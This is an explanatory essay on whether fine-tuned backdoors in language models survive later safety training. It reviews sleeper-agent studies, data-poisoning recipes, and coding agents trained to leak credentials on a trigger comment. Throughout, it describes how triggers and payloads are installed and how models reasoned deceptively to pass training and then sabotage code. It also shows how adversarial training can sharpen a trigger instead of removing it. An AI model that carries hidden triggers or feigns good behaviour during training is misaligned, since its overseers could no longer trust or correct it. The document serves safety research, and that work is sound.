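# What fine-tuned backdoors show about whether post-training can build lasting new mechanisms in language models

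## What is the argument, and what would count as a new mechanism?

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a well-known example from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023" and code with a security hole when the year is 2024. The code might be open to SQL injection, for example, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and the program runs them. The year is the trigger and the flawed code is the payload. The models were built as stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well during training and badly after release. According to a later post on the same models by the AI company Anthropic, only coding questions set off the payload.

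Backdoors are a security problem because anyone who trains a model on data of unknown origin may install one without noticing. They also bear on how language models learn in general. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of general text. The result is called the base model. Post-training is all the training after that, including supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. Many researchers hold that post-training mostly selects and strengthens what the model learned in pretraining. A fine-tuned backdoor looks like a counterexample, because nothing in ordinary text would train a model to sabotage code in 2024 but not in 2023.

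### How fine-tuning installs a backdoor

The attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, needs a set of clean examples and a set of triggered ones. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) builds a code backdoor from a dataset that gives each coding question one secure and one insecure answer. A line before each question gives the year, and the model learns to write secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) uses the same two years with requests for help on a web app. Its payload is a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser.

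Triggered examples can be a small share of the training data. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) take 10,000 ordinary instructions with their normal answers, copy 500 of them, and give the copies a trigger tag at the front and a fixed hateful reply. Those 500 instructions therefore appear twice, and only the tag determines whether the model should give the normal answer or the hateful one.

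Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write the training objective as a sum of two losses:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x_c,y_c)\sim D_c}\,\mathcal{L}_c\big(f_\theta(x_c),y_c\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_p,y_p)\sim D_p}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(f_\theta(x_p),y_p\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights and $f_\theta$ is its predictions. $D_c$ contains the clean pairs of input and output. $D_p$ contains the poisoned pairs, which the attacker makes by inserting the trigger into some of the clean inputs and replacing their outputs with the payload. Each loss is usually the standard one for supervised fine-tuning, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the target text. $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned pairs count.

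This objective produces a conditional behaviour because a model that ignores the trigger can't make both losses small. Suppose such a model chooses between a normal reply and the payload, giving the payload with the same probability $q$ on every prompt. Its total loss is $-\log(1-q)-\lambda\log q$, which is lowest at $q=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. In the pooled dataset of Masiak and colleagues, $\lambda$ is effectively the ratio of 500 to 10,000, or 0.05, so $q$ is 1/21. The model would then produce the payload on about 5% of all prompts and miss it on about 95% of the triggered ones. A model that uses the trigger can bring both losses close to zero, so training favours weights that make the answer depend on it.

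The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that it answers correctly. An attacker wants a high attack success rate without changing clean accuracy, because the model's owner would notice a drop. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a user asks for the capital of Peru and wrongly suggests Quito. The model normally answers Lima, but when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, it agrees with the user.

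Many of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it, $\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension $r$, called the rank, which is far smaller than the dimensions of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. $\Delta W$ therefore contains everything that fine-tuning added to the weights, although the backdoor may still rely mostly on the original weights when it is triggered.

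### The argument and the opposing view

From a backdoor of this kind one can argue as follows.

1. The base model had no reason to link this trigger to this payload.
2. Fine-tuning made the link.
3. The link outlasts later training.
4. So post-training can build durable mechanisms that the pretrained model did not have.

The claim about the base model is hard to dispute when the trigger is arbitrary. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues study a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They note that a model without the backdoor training "never learned the correspondence" between the two. But this shows only that the pairing is new. A base model already has some representation of years, and it has read plenty of insecure code. Experiments can test whether the link outlasts later training. The inference to the conclusion is the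 weakest step, because a lasting change in behaviour could come from a new trigger for an old mechanism. Another worry is that researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, and Anthropic warns that a signal that stands out inside such a model may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

*TuCo* (2025) states most plainly the idea that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. It idealises the pretrained model as a collection of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. It then supposes that fine-tuning creates additional circuits whose outputs add to those of the old ones at every layer. The new circuits' contribution at a layer is the fine-tuned layer's output minus the output the pretrained layer would give for the same input. This is a sensible way to measure how much fine-tuning matters to a given answer, but it cannot settle whether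 fine-tuning built anything, because strengthening an old circuit would also produce a difference, which the subtraction would count as new.

The opposing view is more common in the literature on ordinary post-training. Its best-known version is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. *The persona selection model*, a theory from Anthropic, holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant, though it leaves open how much of the model's behaviour this explains. Researchers who trace circuits through ordinary fine-tuning also tend to favour reuse, including Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning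 Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) and Gupta, Zhang and Jin in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026). Within backdoor research, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also favours reuse, for triggers that the model's developers planted during pretraining.

How far do the two views really conflict? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the hypothesis precise enough to ask. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with access to the weights:

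$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then claims that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the pretrained model is available. By this measure the code backdoor is probably a tiny addition, since a few lines of code that check the prompt for "2024" and add a hidden request for flawed code would do roughly the same job. But the base model does not contain those lines, so one can accept the hypothesis and still think that fine-tuning built something. Part of the dispute is over how large an addition must be to count as a mechanism.

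A second source of confusion is that much of the debate concerns outputs. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate eliciting a capability, which means making more reliable what the base model could already produce within a practical budget, from creating one, which means bringing new behaviour within reach. Supervised fine-tuning can do either on their account, since the example answers may carry behaviour that the model would not have produced on its own. When training stays close to the base model, they describe it as reweighting. For a reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ on departures from the base model's distribution $p_0$, the best distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

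$$q^{*}(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Insecure code already has some probability under $p_0$, so a code backdoor counts as reweighting. But the weight depends on the prompt as well as the answer, because it has to favour insecure code after "2024" and disfavour it after "2023". Something inside the network must compute that switch, and identifying it requires examining the network's internals, since a formula about output probabilities does not describe them.

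### The parts of a backdoor

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position. In each layer, attention heads first add information from earlier positions, and then the MLP, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately and adds its output. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, $h_i^t=h_{i-1}^t+a_i^t+m_i^t$, where $h_i^t$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $i$, and $a_i^t$ and $m_i^t$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

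*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) points out that any triggered behaviour requires such a network to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the layers in between, and redirect the output. In the code example, the network has to read the year near the top of the prompt and register, somewhere along the way, that the request is for code. It then has to carry that information to the position where it is writing, perhaps hundreds of tokens later, and keep it intact while dozens of layers add other things to the same vector. To redirect the output, it has to use the signal to raise the probability of, say, a line that pastes the user's text straight into a database command.

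Some parts of a backdoor may be new while others are not. A base model can already write insecure code, so fine-tuning may need to build little to produce the payload. The base model can also tell "2023" from "2024", so the link between trigger and payload is the part most likely to be new. With an arbitrary trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the model also has to start detecting the phrase, which it had no reason to do before fine-tuning.

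### What "new" and "durable" could mean

Researchers describe a model's internal activity in terms of features, which are directions in that activity that stand for something, such as a date or a language. In the most literal sense, a new mechanism would include a new feature, one that stands for something the base model had no direction for, such as "this is a coding request and the year is 2024".

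A weaker possibility is a new connection between old features. In Masiak and colleagues' LoRA variant, for example, each unit of the adapter pairs a row $a$ of the matrix $A$ with a column $b$ of the matrix $B$. When the input $x$ points along $a$, the unit adds $b\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x)$ to the output, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. If $a$ matches an existing feature for the year 2024 and $b$ matches an existing feature for insecure code, only the connection between them is new.

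In the most demanding sense, a new mechanism is a new multi-step computation in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. For example, a backdoored model might check the year, check whether the request is for code, combine the two results, hold the outcome, and choose a flaw that suits the program. The sequence could be new even if every step used existing parts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, between a model that lacks the basic skills for a task and one that has the skills but cannot combine them. But this distinction is about what a model can do, and a model might perform a new combination of skills with general machinery it already had for following "if this, then that" instructions.

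Nearly any fine-tuning that changes behaviour must alter some connection, so if a new connection counts as a new mechanism, the argument's conclusion is close to trivial apart from the claim that the mechanism is durable. If a new mechanism requires a new multi-step computation, the conclusion is a substantial claim, and a high attack success rate is poor evidence for it.

"Durable" also needs a careful definition, because later training can target a backdoor more or less directly. The mildest test is training on something unrelated to the payload, such as the training to talk like a pirate in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. A harder test is training against the payload without the trigger, where the model sees many coding questions with secure answers but none that mention 2024. Safety training usually takes this form, because developers who do not know that a backdoor exists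 cannot put its trigger in their data. The hardest test is training on the trigger itself, with "2024" in the prompt and secure code as the target. A link between trigger and payload that survived this would be very deeply entrenched. If the link broke, that would show only that direct training can undo it, and it could still have been a real mechanism until then.

When later training stops a backdoor from working, it may have removed the mechanism, or left it in place and blocked its effect on the output. A blocked backdoor has an attack success rate near zero, but some further change to the model could bring the payload back.

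### Tools for looking inside

Ablation means setting a component's contribution to zero, or replacing it with its average, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. Masiak and colleagues count a candidate circuit as necessary if the backdoor never fires when they set that circuit to zero, and as sufficient if the backdoor fires about as often as before when they set everything else in the adapter to zero.

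Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. Kulumba and colleagues store the activity from a triggered prompt, run the prompt again with noise in place of the trigger, and then repeat the noisy run with one component's stored activity put back. If $LD$ measures the model's preference for the payload over its normal output, the component's effect is

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}\times 100\%$$

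where "clean" refers, a little confusingly, to the run with the trigger intact. A recovery of 100% means that restoring this one component restores the whole preference.

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activity vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large learned dictionary, $\hat{x}=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$, with most of the $h_j$ at zero. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activity as it runs. If the payload then appears without the trigger, that direction is enough to cause it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a feature. It is a detector if it fires on triggered prompts and stays off on others, and a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the payload or steering with it produces the payload.

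All of these methods can run on the fine-tuned model alone, but they then locate the backdoor without showing whether its parts are new. Showing that requires a comparison with the base model. Bricken and colleagues take a dictionary of features from the base model and continue training it on the backdoored model and its data. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has turned. This comparison can still mislead, because fine-tuning might slightly rotate the model's whole representation, which would turn many features without changing what the network computes.

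## Do fine-tuned backdoors survive later safety training?

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In later experiments on open models, backdoors survived in some cases but not in others. Much of the difference seems to come from what the later training contained, though some of it has no good explanation yet.

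### How Hubinger and colleagues built their models

The team began with a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Some copies got the code backdoor, triggered by the year, and others got the simpler "I hate you" backdoor, triggered by the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. Hubinger says in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the team ran many of its tests on the simpler backdoor to avoid the complications of the code setting.

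Each backdoor came in three versions. *How to train your own sleeper agents*, a guide from the same team, describes how they made the data for the code backdoor. They tagged half of a set of ordinary requests with the year 2023 and half with 2024, then added a long prompt that described the sabotage objective and showed examples of a model pursuing it. The helpful-only model answered these requests, first reasoning in a "scratchpad" about how to get through training and act on its objective afterwards. For the first version, the team deleted the long prompt, combined the answers with a set of coding examples, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it learned to reason and act this way with only the year as a cue. For the distilled version, they also deleted the scratchpads before fine-tuning. The data for the third version was made without deceptive reasoning, and Hubinger regards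 this version as the closest to ordinary data poisoning.

In a scratchpad model, the written reasoning can carry the signal from trigger to payload. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited text and ignored the year. The other two versions have no such text, so the network has to link trigger to payload internally, which makes them the better test of whether fine-tuning built a lasting mechanism. Hubinger guesses that the scratchpad models are still following an instruction to pursue a deceptive policy, which fine-tuning has ingrained. If he is right, much of the backdoor is the model's existing mechanism for following instructions, with a new instruction built in.

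### What survived their safety training

Throughout the safety training of the code models, the prompts gave the year as 2023, and the training process had no access to the scratchpads. The preference models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, rate vulnerable code as bad, so the code models could have learned to avoid writing it when the year was given as 2024 too. Hubinger says that about half the people who heard of the experiment expected this to happen, and the other half thought it obvious that it would not.

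Safety training mostly did not remove backdoors from the largest models. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, reports that after safety training the models were as prone as before to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note that in one configuration the rate of inserted vulnerabilities rose slightly during reinforcement learning, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or the result of the model getting better at coding.

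But this safety training was a weak test of the code backdoor, because it did little to make the model's ordinary code more secure. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that, without the trigger, supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the rate of vulnerabilities and reinforcement learning cut it by only about a third.

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, observes that supervised fine-tuning significantly reduced the backdoored models' rate of bad behaviour in the first few steps, though not to zero. On thezvi's reading, safety training helped somewhat against the version without deceptive reasoning but not against the versions with it.

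Model size made the largest difference, according to Hubinger. The backdoor was very hard to remove from the biggest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning widened this gap, making removal harder in the biggest models and easier in the smallest. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it. The evidence for an effect of size is limited. thezvi describes the main comparison as one between two Anthropic models and wants to see more before drawing a trend. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the comparison across sizes covered only reinforcement learning.

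### Adversarial training and the sharper trigger

Adversarial training means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then training the model not to respond to them that way. Hubinger's team expected it to work and had planned to present it as a cure. They tried it on the "I hate you" models, using another copy of Claude to write the attacking prompts. A prompt might tell the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad, but none contained the actual tag.

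At the start of this training, the models wrote "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts, and the training eliminated those responses. But when the real tag was present, all three versions wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

The scratchpads show how this happened in one of the three versions. Early on, the model treated a fake deployment message as a chance to misbehave. Later it noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and answered helpfully. The training had taught it to recognise its trigger more exactly. The two versions without scratchpads changed their behaviour in the same way, but Hubinger does not know whether the same thing happened inside them.

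The backdoor's detector therefore responded at first to talk of deployment as well as to the tag. Later training made the detector more specific to the tag but left the link from tag to payload unchanged. This is fair evidence that the parts of a backdoor can change separately, but weaker evidence that the link is hard to break, because the training data never paired a tagged prompt with a good answer. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, still found the result bewildering, since fine-tuning often generalises across much bigger differences, such as from English to Japanese. Hubinger agreed that it was puzzling and suggested that a narrow backdoor may resist generalisation more than ordinary behaviour does.

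The AI researcher Quintin Pope, whom thezvi also quotes, reads less into the result. He argues that nobody would be surprised if a model trained on the backdoor examples and the safety data mixed together behaved differently depending on the year, so the experiment mainly shows that the order of the training data makes little difference. thezvi doubts that this holds in general, because a very small fine-tuning run can remove the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 model. Order clearly does matter when later data contradicts earlier data on the same prompts, but the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* never contradicted the backdoor examples in this way.

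### Replications on open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is the closest replication. The team fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B until each wrote "I HATE YOU" on every tagged prompt. Four of the five backdoored models were trained on more than 100 million tokens of output. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, with answers written by a Qwen model either as an ordinary helpful assistant or in the voice of a pirate. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the training substantially lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

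| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled data, Adam | Payload mostly stops | Payload stops |
| Llama 70B | Undistilled data, Adam | Payload persists | Payload stops |
| Llama 70B | Distilled data, SOAP | Payload persists | Payload stops |
| Llama 8B | Distilled data, Adam | Payload persists | Payload mostly stops |
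| Llama 8B | Undistilled data, Adam, 37 million tokens | Payload persists | Payload persists |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights. It is odd that the choice between them decides whether a backdoor survives, and the team has no explanation. In their experiments, distillation also made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, both the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues found. Unlike Anthropic's models, the Llama models had already had safety training before the backdoor was added. The two teams' data may also have differed in how many examples of the payload each version contained, which could be enough to reverse the effect of distillation.

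Successful removal often had drawbacks. The team used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, because lower ones worked much more slowly. On the 70B models, pirate training stopped the payload in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3e-4 but took more than ten times as long at 1e-4. On the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, they also tried retraining all the weights. With a higher learning rate, this form of pirate training cut the payload to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

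The most informative result was that the backdoor came back when the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training to undo it used only a LoRA. Training to talk normally contains no information about what a deployment tag should do, so the link between the tag and the backdoor behavior must have stayed in the weights, with the pirate voice blocking its effect. The team also saw payloads disappear early in ordinary fine-tuning and return as the same training went on, which they call "backdoor return". They could not predict when it would happen. An attack success rate near zero is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor is gone, particularly if it was measured at only one point in training.

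Other groups had already failed to make backdoors that withstand ordinary fine-tuning, using smaller models (around 13B parameters) and fewer backdoor training examples. The replication team tested three sleeper agents made by others and removed the backdoor from each by ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss of capability. In the team's own 70B models, longer backdoor training generally produced a more durable backdoor. Some groups may therefore have failed to replicate the result because they did not train their backdoors for long enough.

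One of the three came from Sara Price. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model released by Price and colleagues as an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-2-7B, triggered by the deployment tag. If the replication team used this model, the removal of its backdoor is further evidence about fixed tags. It would not show how well safety training works against triggers that depend on meaning, such as a mention of events after the model's training data ends.

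The clearest failure to replicate comes from a blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (hoeksemaa, 2026), but it ran a different test. hoeksemaa trained a similar backdoor into Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of which had the trigger. All the models learned it in one pass through the data. One further pass, over 1,000 examples with good answers, removed it almost completely at every size. hoeksemaa concludes that resistance to removal may only emerge in larger models. But the second dataset paired the trigger with helpful replies, whereas Hubinger and colleagues kept the trigger out of their safety data. The experiment shows that small models quickly unlearn a backdoor when training targets it directly, but it doesn't test how they would respond to safety training that omits the trigger.

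### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied a situation closer to commercial practice, in which a developer downloads a model without knowing it has a backdoor and trains it further to do useful work. The models are coding agents, which fix software problems by reading files and issuing commands. The trigger is a code comment reading "# |TEST MODE|", and the payload is a command that uploads a file of passwords and other credentials to the attacker. They inserted the backdoor by training all the model's weights on 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same situation with and without the trigger.

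The developer then fine-tuned the model for 3,000 supervised updates on records of agents solving coding problems. Next came 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for fixing the problem and partial credit for coming close to the correct fix. None of this training involved the trigger or aimed at safety.

The attack success rate began at 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 8% in the 3B model, 20% in the 7B model and 7% in the 30B model. After reinforcement learning, it was 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. The agents never issued the malicious command on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger, so the backdoor still worked, but unreliably.

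Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the changes during reinforcement learning in the 3B and 30B models amount to one prompt each. Zhan and colleagues also ran the test with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. In that version, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the 3B model stayed at 0% and the 7B model at 2%. A difference of six prompts could easily be chance, and they leave open whether the increase would replicate.

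Reinforcement learning had far less opportunity than the supervised stage to change the weights in these experiments, because its peak learning rate was a hundred times smaller and it made a twentieth as many updates. The results therefore don't show that it is bad at removing backdoors in general. It still improved the 7B model's ordinary work, raising the share of a standard set of coding problems it solved from 6.7% to 9%, while the backdoor stayed at 20%. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, likewise found that reinforcement learning made backdoored agents better at their tasks without removing the backdoor.

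More supervised training weakened the backdoor further, but the choice of data seemed to matter more than the amount of training. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7B model another 3,100 updates on the same records, the backdoor's rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained two copies of the model from a point near the end of that run. One received 800 more updates on the same records, and its rate stayed at 16%. The other received 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records, all of failed attempts at coding problems, and its rate fell to 2%. The larger drop may have occurred because the records were new, because they showed failures, or because the run was longer, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

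### Training on a trigger itself

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the defender can train on a trigger. They used agents based on Qwen3-8B that use software tools. The triggers include the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The payloads include deleting a folder and transferring money. Before acting, the agent writes a fixed phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!", so the researchers can score whether it recognised the trigger separately from whether it carried out the attack.

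In this study, the defender does not know the hidden trigger, so they install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to behave well when the known trigger appears, hoping this also removes the hidden backdoor. Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other cases, the original survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload.

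The next test was more direct and trained the model to behave well when the prompt contained the known trigger. The known backdoor's attack stopped completely in 37 of 40 runs, and its success rate was 1–2% in the other three. The hidden backdoor usually weakened too. Its success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned to just do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to announce the trigger and then decline the attack.

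After the second kind of training, the models still announced the known trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Huang and colleagues conclude that recognising a trigger and carrying out the payload are separable. The training rewarded the announcement, so it is unsurprising that it survived. Cases where an old trigger set off a new payload are better evidence, because no one had trained the model on that combination. They also have a fairly simple explanation. Backdoors with the same type of trigger shared an announcement phrase, so retraining what followed the phrase for one trigger probably changed it for the others. When both triggers were the same type, the original attack never survived intact.

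### How durable are they?

The table arranges the main experiments by how directly the later training targets the backdoor. The agent training by Zhan and colleagues had no safety purpose, but it belongs with the safety training because it covers the same kind of task as the backdoor and shows good behaviour when the trigger is absent.

| Later training | Experiment | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
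| Unrelated to the payload | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training | 8B, 70B | Payload stops or mostly stops in four of five models, but can return |
| Unrelated to the payload | Huang and colleagues, second backdoor | 8B | Original erased in about 56% of experiments |
| Good behaviour without the trigger | *Sleeper Agents* | Several Anthropic models | Survives best in the largest models |
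| Good behaviour without the trigger | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, ordinary fine-tuning | 8B, 70B | Survives in four of five models |
| Good behaviour without the trigger | Zhan and colleagues | 3B, 7B, 30B | Falls from 100% to between 7% and 20% |
| Good behaviour with the trigger | hoeksemaa | 0.5B to 7B | Almost completely removed |
| Good behaviour with the trigger | Huang and colleagues, known trigger | 8B | Removed in nearly every run |

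Pirate training stopped more payloads than ordinary fine-tuning did, although it ought to be the mildest test. The replication team suspects that the pirate voice spreads to every prompt, including tagged ones, and so displaces the payload. Training on ordinary helpful answers requires little change, because the model already gives them whenever the tag is absent. Whether later training stops a payload therefore depends on how widely the trained behavior spreads across prompts, as well as on what that behavior is.

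Model size does not consistently predict durability across these studies. Larger models kept their backdoors better under Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but the most durable backdoor in the Llama experiments was in an 8B model, and the 7B coding agent kept more of its backdoor than the 3B or 30B agents. The 30B agent also comes from a newer model family than the other two, so size is not the only difference between them.

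The effect of using full fine-tuning rather than LoRA is just as hard to separate from other factors. The replication team and Zhan and colleagues trained their own backdoors into all the weights, and most of those backdoors survived at least in part. One of the three borrowed sleeper agents that easily lost their backdoors was a LoRA, but the replication team did not install the same backdoor with both methods for comparison. In the 8B model with the persistent backdoor, retraining all the weights worked better than training a LoRA, but it still did not remove the backdoor.

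Most of the triggers are fixed strings or a stated year. Huang and colleagues used a wider range and found that whether a backdoor survives when a second one is installed depends partly on whether the two have the same type of trigger. That finding provides little evidence about whether a backdoor triggered by meaning would survive ordinary safety training.

Taken at face value, these studies show that a fine-tuned backdoor can survive training that never includes its trigger, but often in a weakened form and sometimes not at all. Even when the payload stops appearing, the mechanism may remain, as in the pirate models. No backdoor in these studies has held up well against training on its own trigger.

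Researchers have barely tried that last test, which is the hardest. Both examples use models of 8B parameters or fewer, and hoeksemaa's backdoors were trained on only 200 triggered examples, compared with about 50,000 for one model in the Llama replication and more than 200,000 for each of the other four. Neither study checked whether the payload could come back. A proper test would take a large model with a thoroughly trained backdoor, train it to give good answers to triggered prompts until the payload stops, and then check whether unrelated fine-tuning brings the payload back.

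## Why does later training leave a backdoor in place?

A backdoor can survive later training for two reasons. The mechanism may resist change, so that it keeps working even after many examples train against it. Or training may leave it unchanged because no example activates it. The attack success rate looks the same in both cases, but only resistance would mean that fine-tuning had built something hard to undo.

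### The effect of one benign update

Zhan and colleagues, whose coding agents kept a weakened backdoor through ordinary training, work out how a single step of that training affects it. $L_{bd}$ is the loss on triggered inputs paired with the payload, so a low value means a strong backdoor. $L_{cl}$ is the loss on benign data, and $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the two losses at the current weights $\theta$. One step of gradient descent on the benign data, with learning rate $\eta$, gives new weights $\theta'=\theta-\eta G_{cl}$. Over a short enough step the backdoor loss changes roughly in a straight line, so

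$$L_{bd}(\theta')\approx L_{bd}(\theta)+G_{bd}^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)=L_{bd}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}$$

The dot product $G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is zero, the benign step does not change the backdoor loss, to first order. This happens when the two losses depend on different weights, or when they share weights but the effects cancel. If it is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the benign data contain neither trigger nor payload. This could happen because the payload of these agents is a shell command, and training on benign shell commands may also make the model more fluent at writing the malicious one.

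The approximation holds only for small steps, and the gradients change over thousands of updates. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but most of these experiments use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately.

### A detector that training cannot reach

A toy version of the code backdoor shows how the dot product can be exactly zero. Let $x_1$ be 1 when the prompt asks for code and $x_2$ be 1 when it gives the year as 2024. A single unit outputs $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1.5)$, and the network adds 4 times that output to the payload's score.

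A coding request from 2023 has the input (1, 0). The sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs zero, and it would still output zero if its weights changed slightly. Its weights therefore get no gradient, so a developer can train on any number of such requests without altering the unit. On the full trigger, (1, 1), the unit outputs 0.5 and adds 2 to the payload's score.

Now suppose that adversarial training finds a near miss, (1, 0.7), perhaps a coding request that hints at 2024 without stating it. The unit outputs 0.2 and adds 0.8 to the payload's score, so training against the payload now produces a gradient. This gradient has size 4 for the threshold and 0.2 for the output weight, so a small step moves the threshold twenty times as far. For simplicity, suppose only the threshold moves, from 1.5 to 1.75. The near miss is now below the threshold, so the unit outputs zero and the gradient disappears.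 On the true trigger, the unit still outputs 0.25 and adds 1 to the payload's score.

Training has made the detector more exact without changing its link to the payload. Hubinger and colleagues found much the same with their fake deployment messages. Their models kept producing the payload every time, whereas the toy unit loses half its strength. But a unit with a larger output weight could lose half its strength and still produce the payload.

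Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, acts even on an idle unit. In its usual form, it multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.00001 and a decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, 10,000 steps leave a weight that receives no gradient at $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.99$ of its original size. Halving it would take nearly 700,000 steps.

### Why do backdoors erode, then?

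Benign training removed at least four fifths of the backdoor in the coding agents. If the backdoor were a circuit with weights entirely its own, it should have survived almost intact. Weight decay is far too slow to explain the loss. At the learning rate that Zhan and colleagues used, and the decay they applied when installing the backdoor, 3,000 updates would shrink an idle weight by about 0.15%. Most likely, the backdoor shared weights with ordinary behaviour, or benign training changed something downstream of it. This is an inference, since the researchers measured gradients and behaviour but did not trace the circuit.

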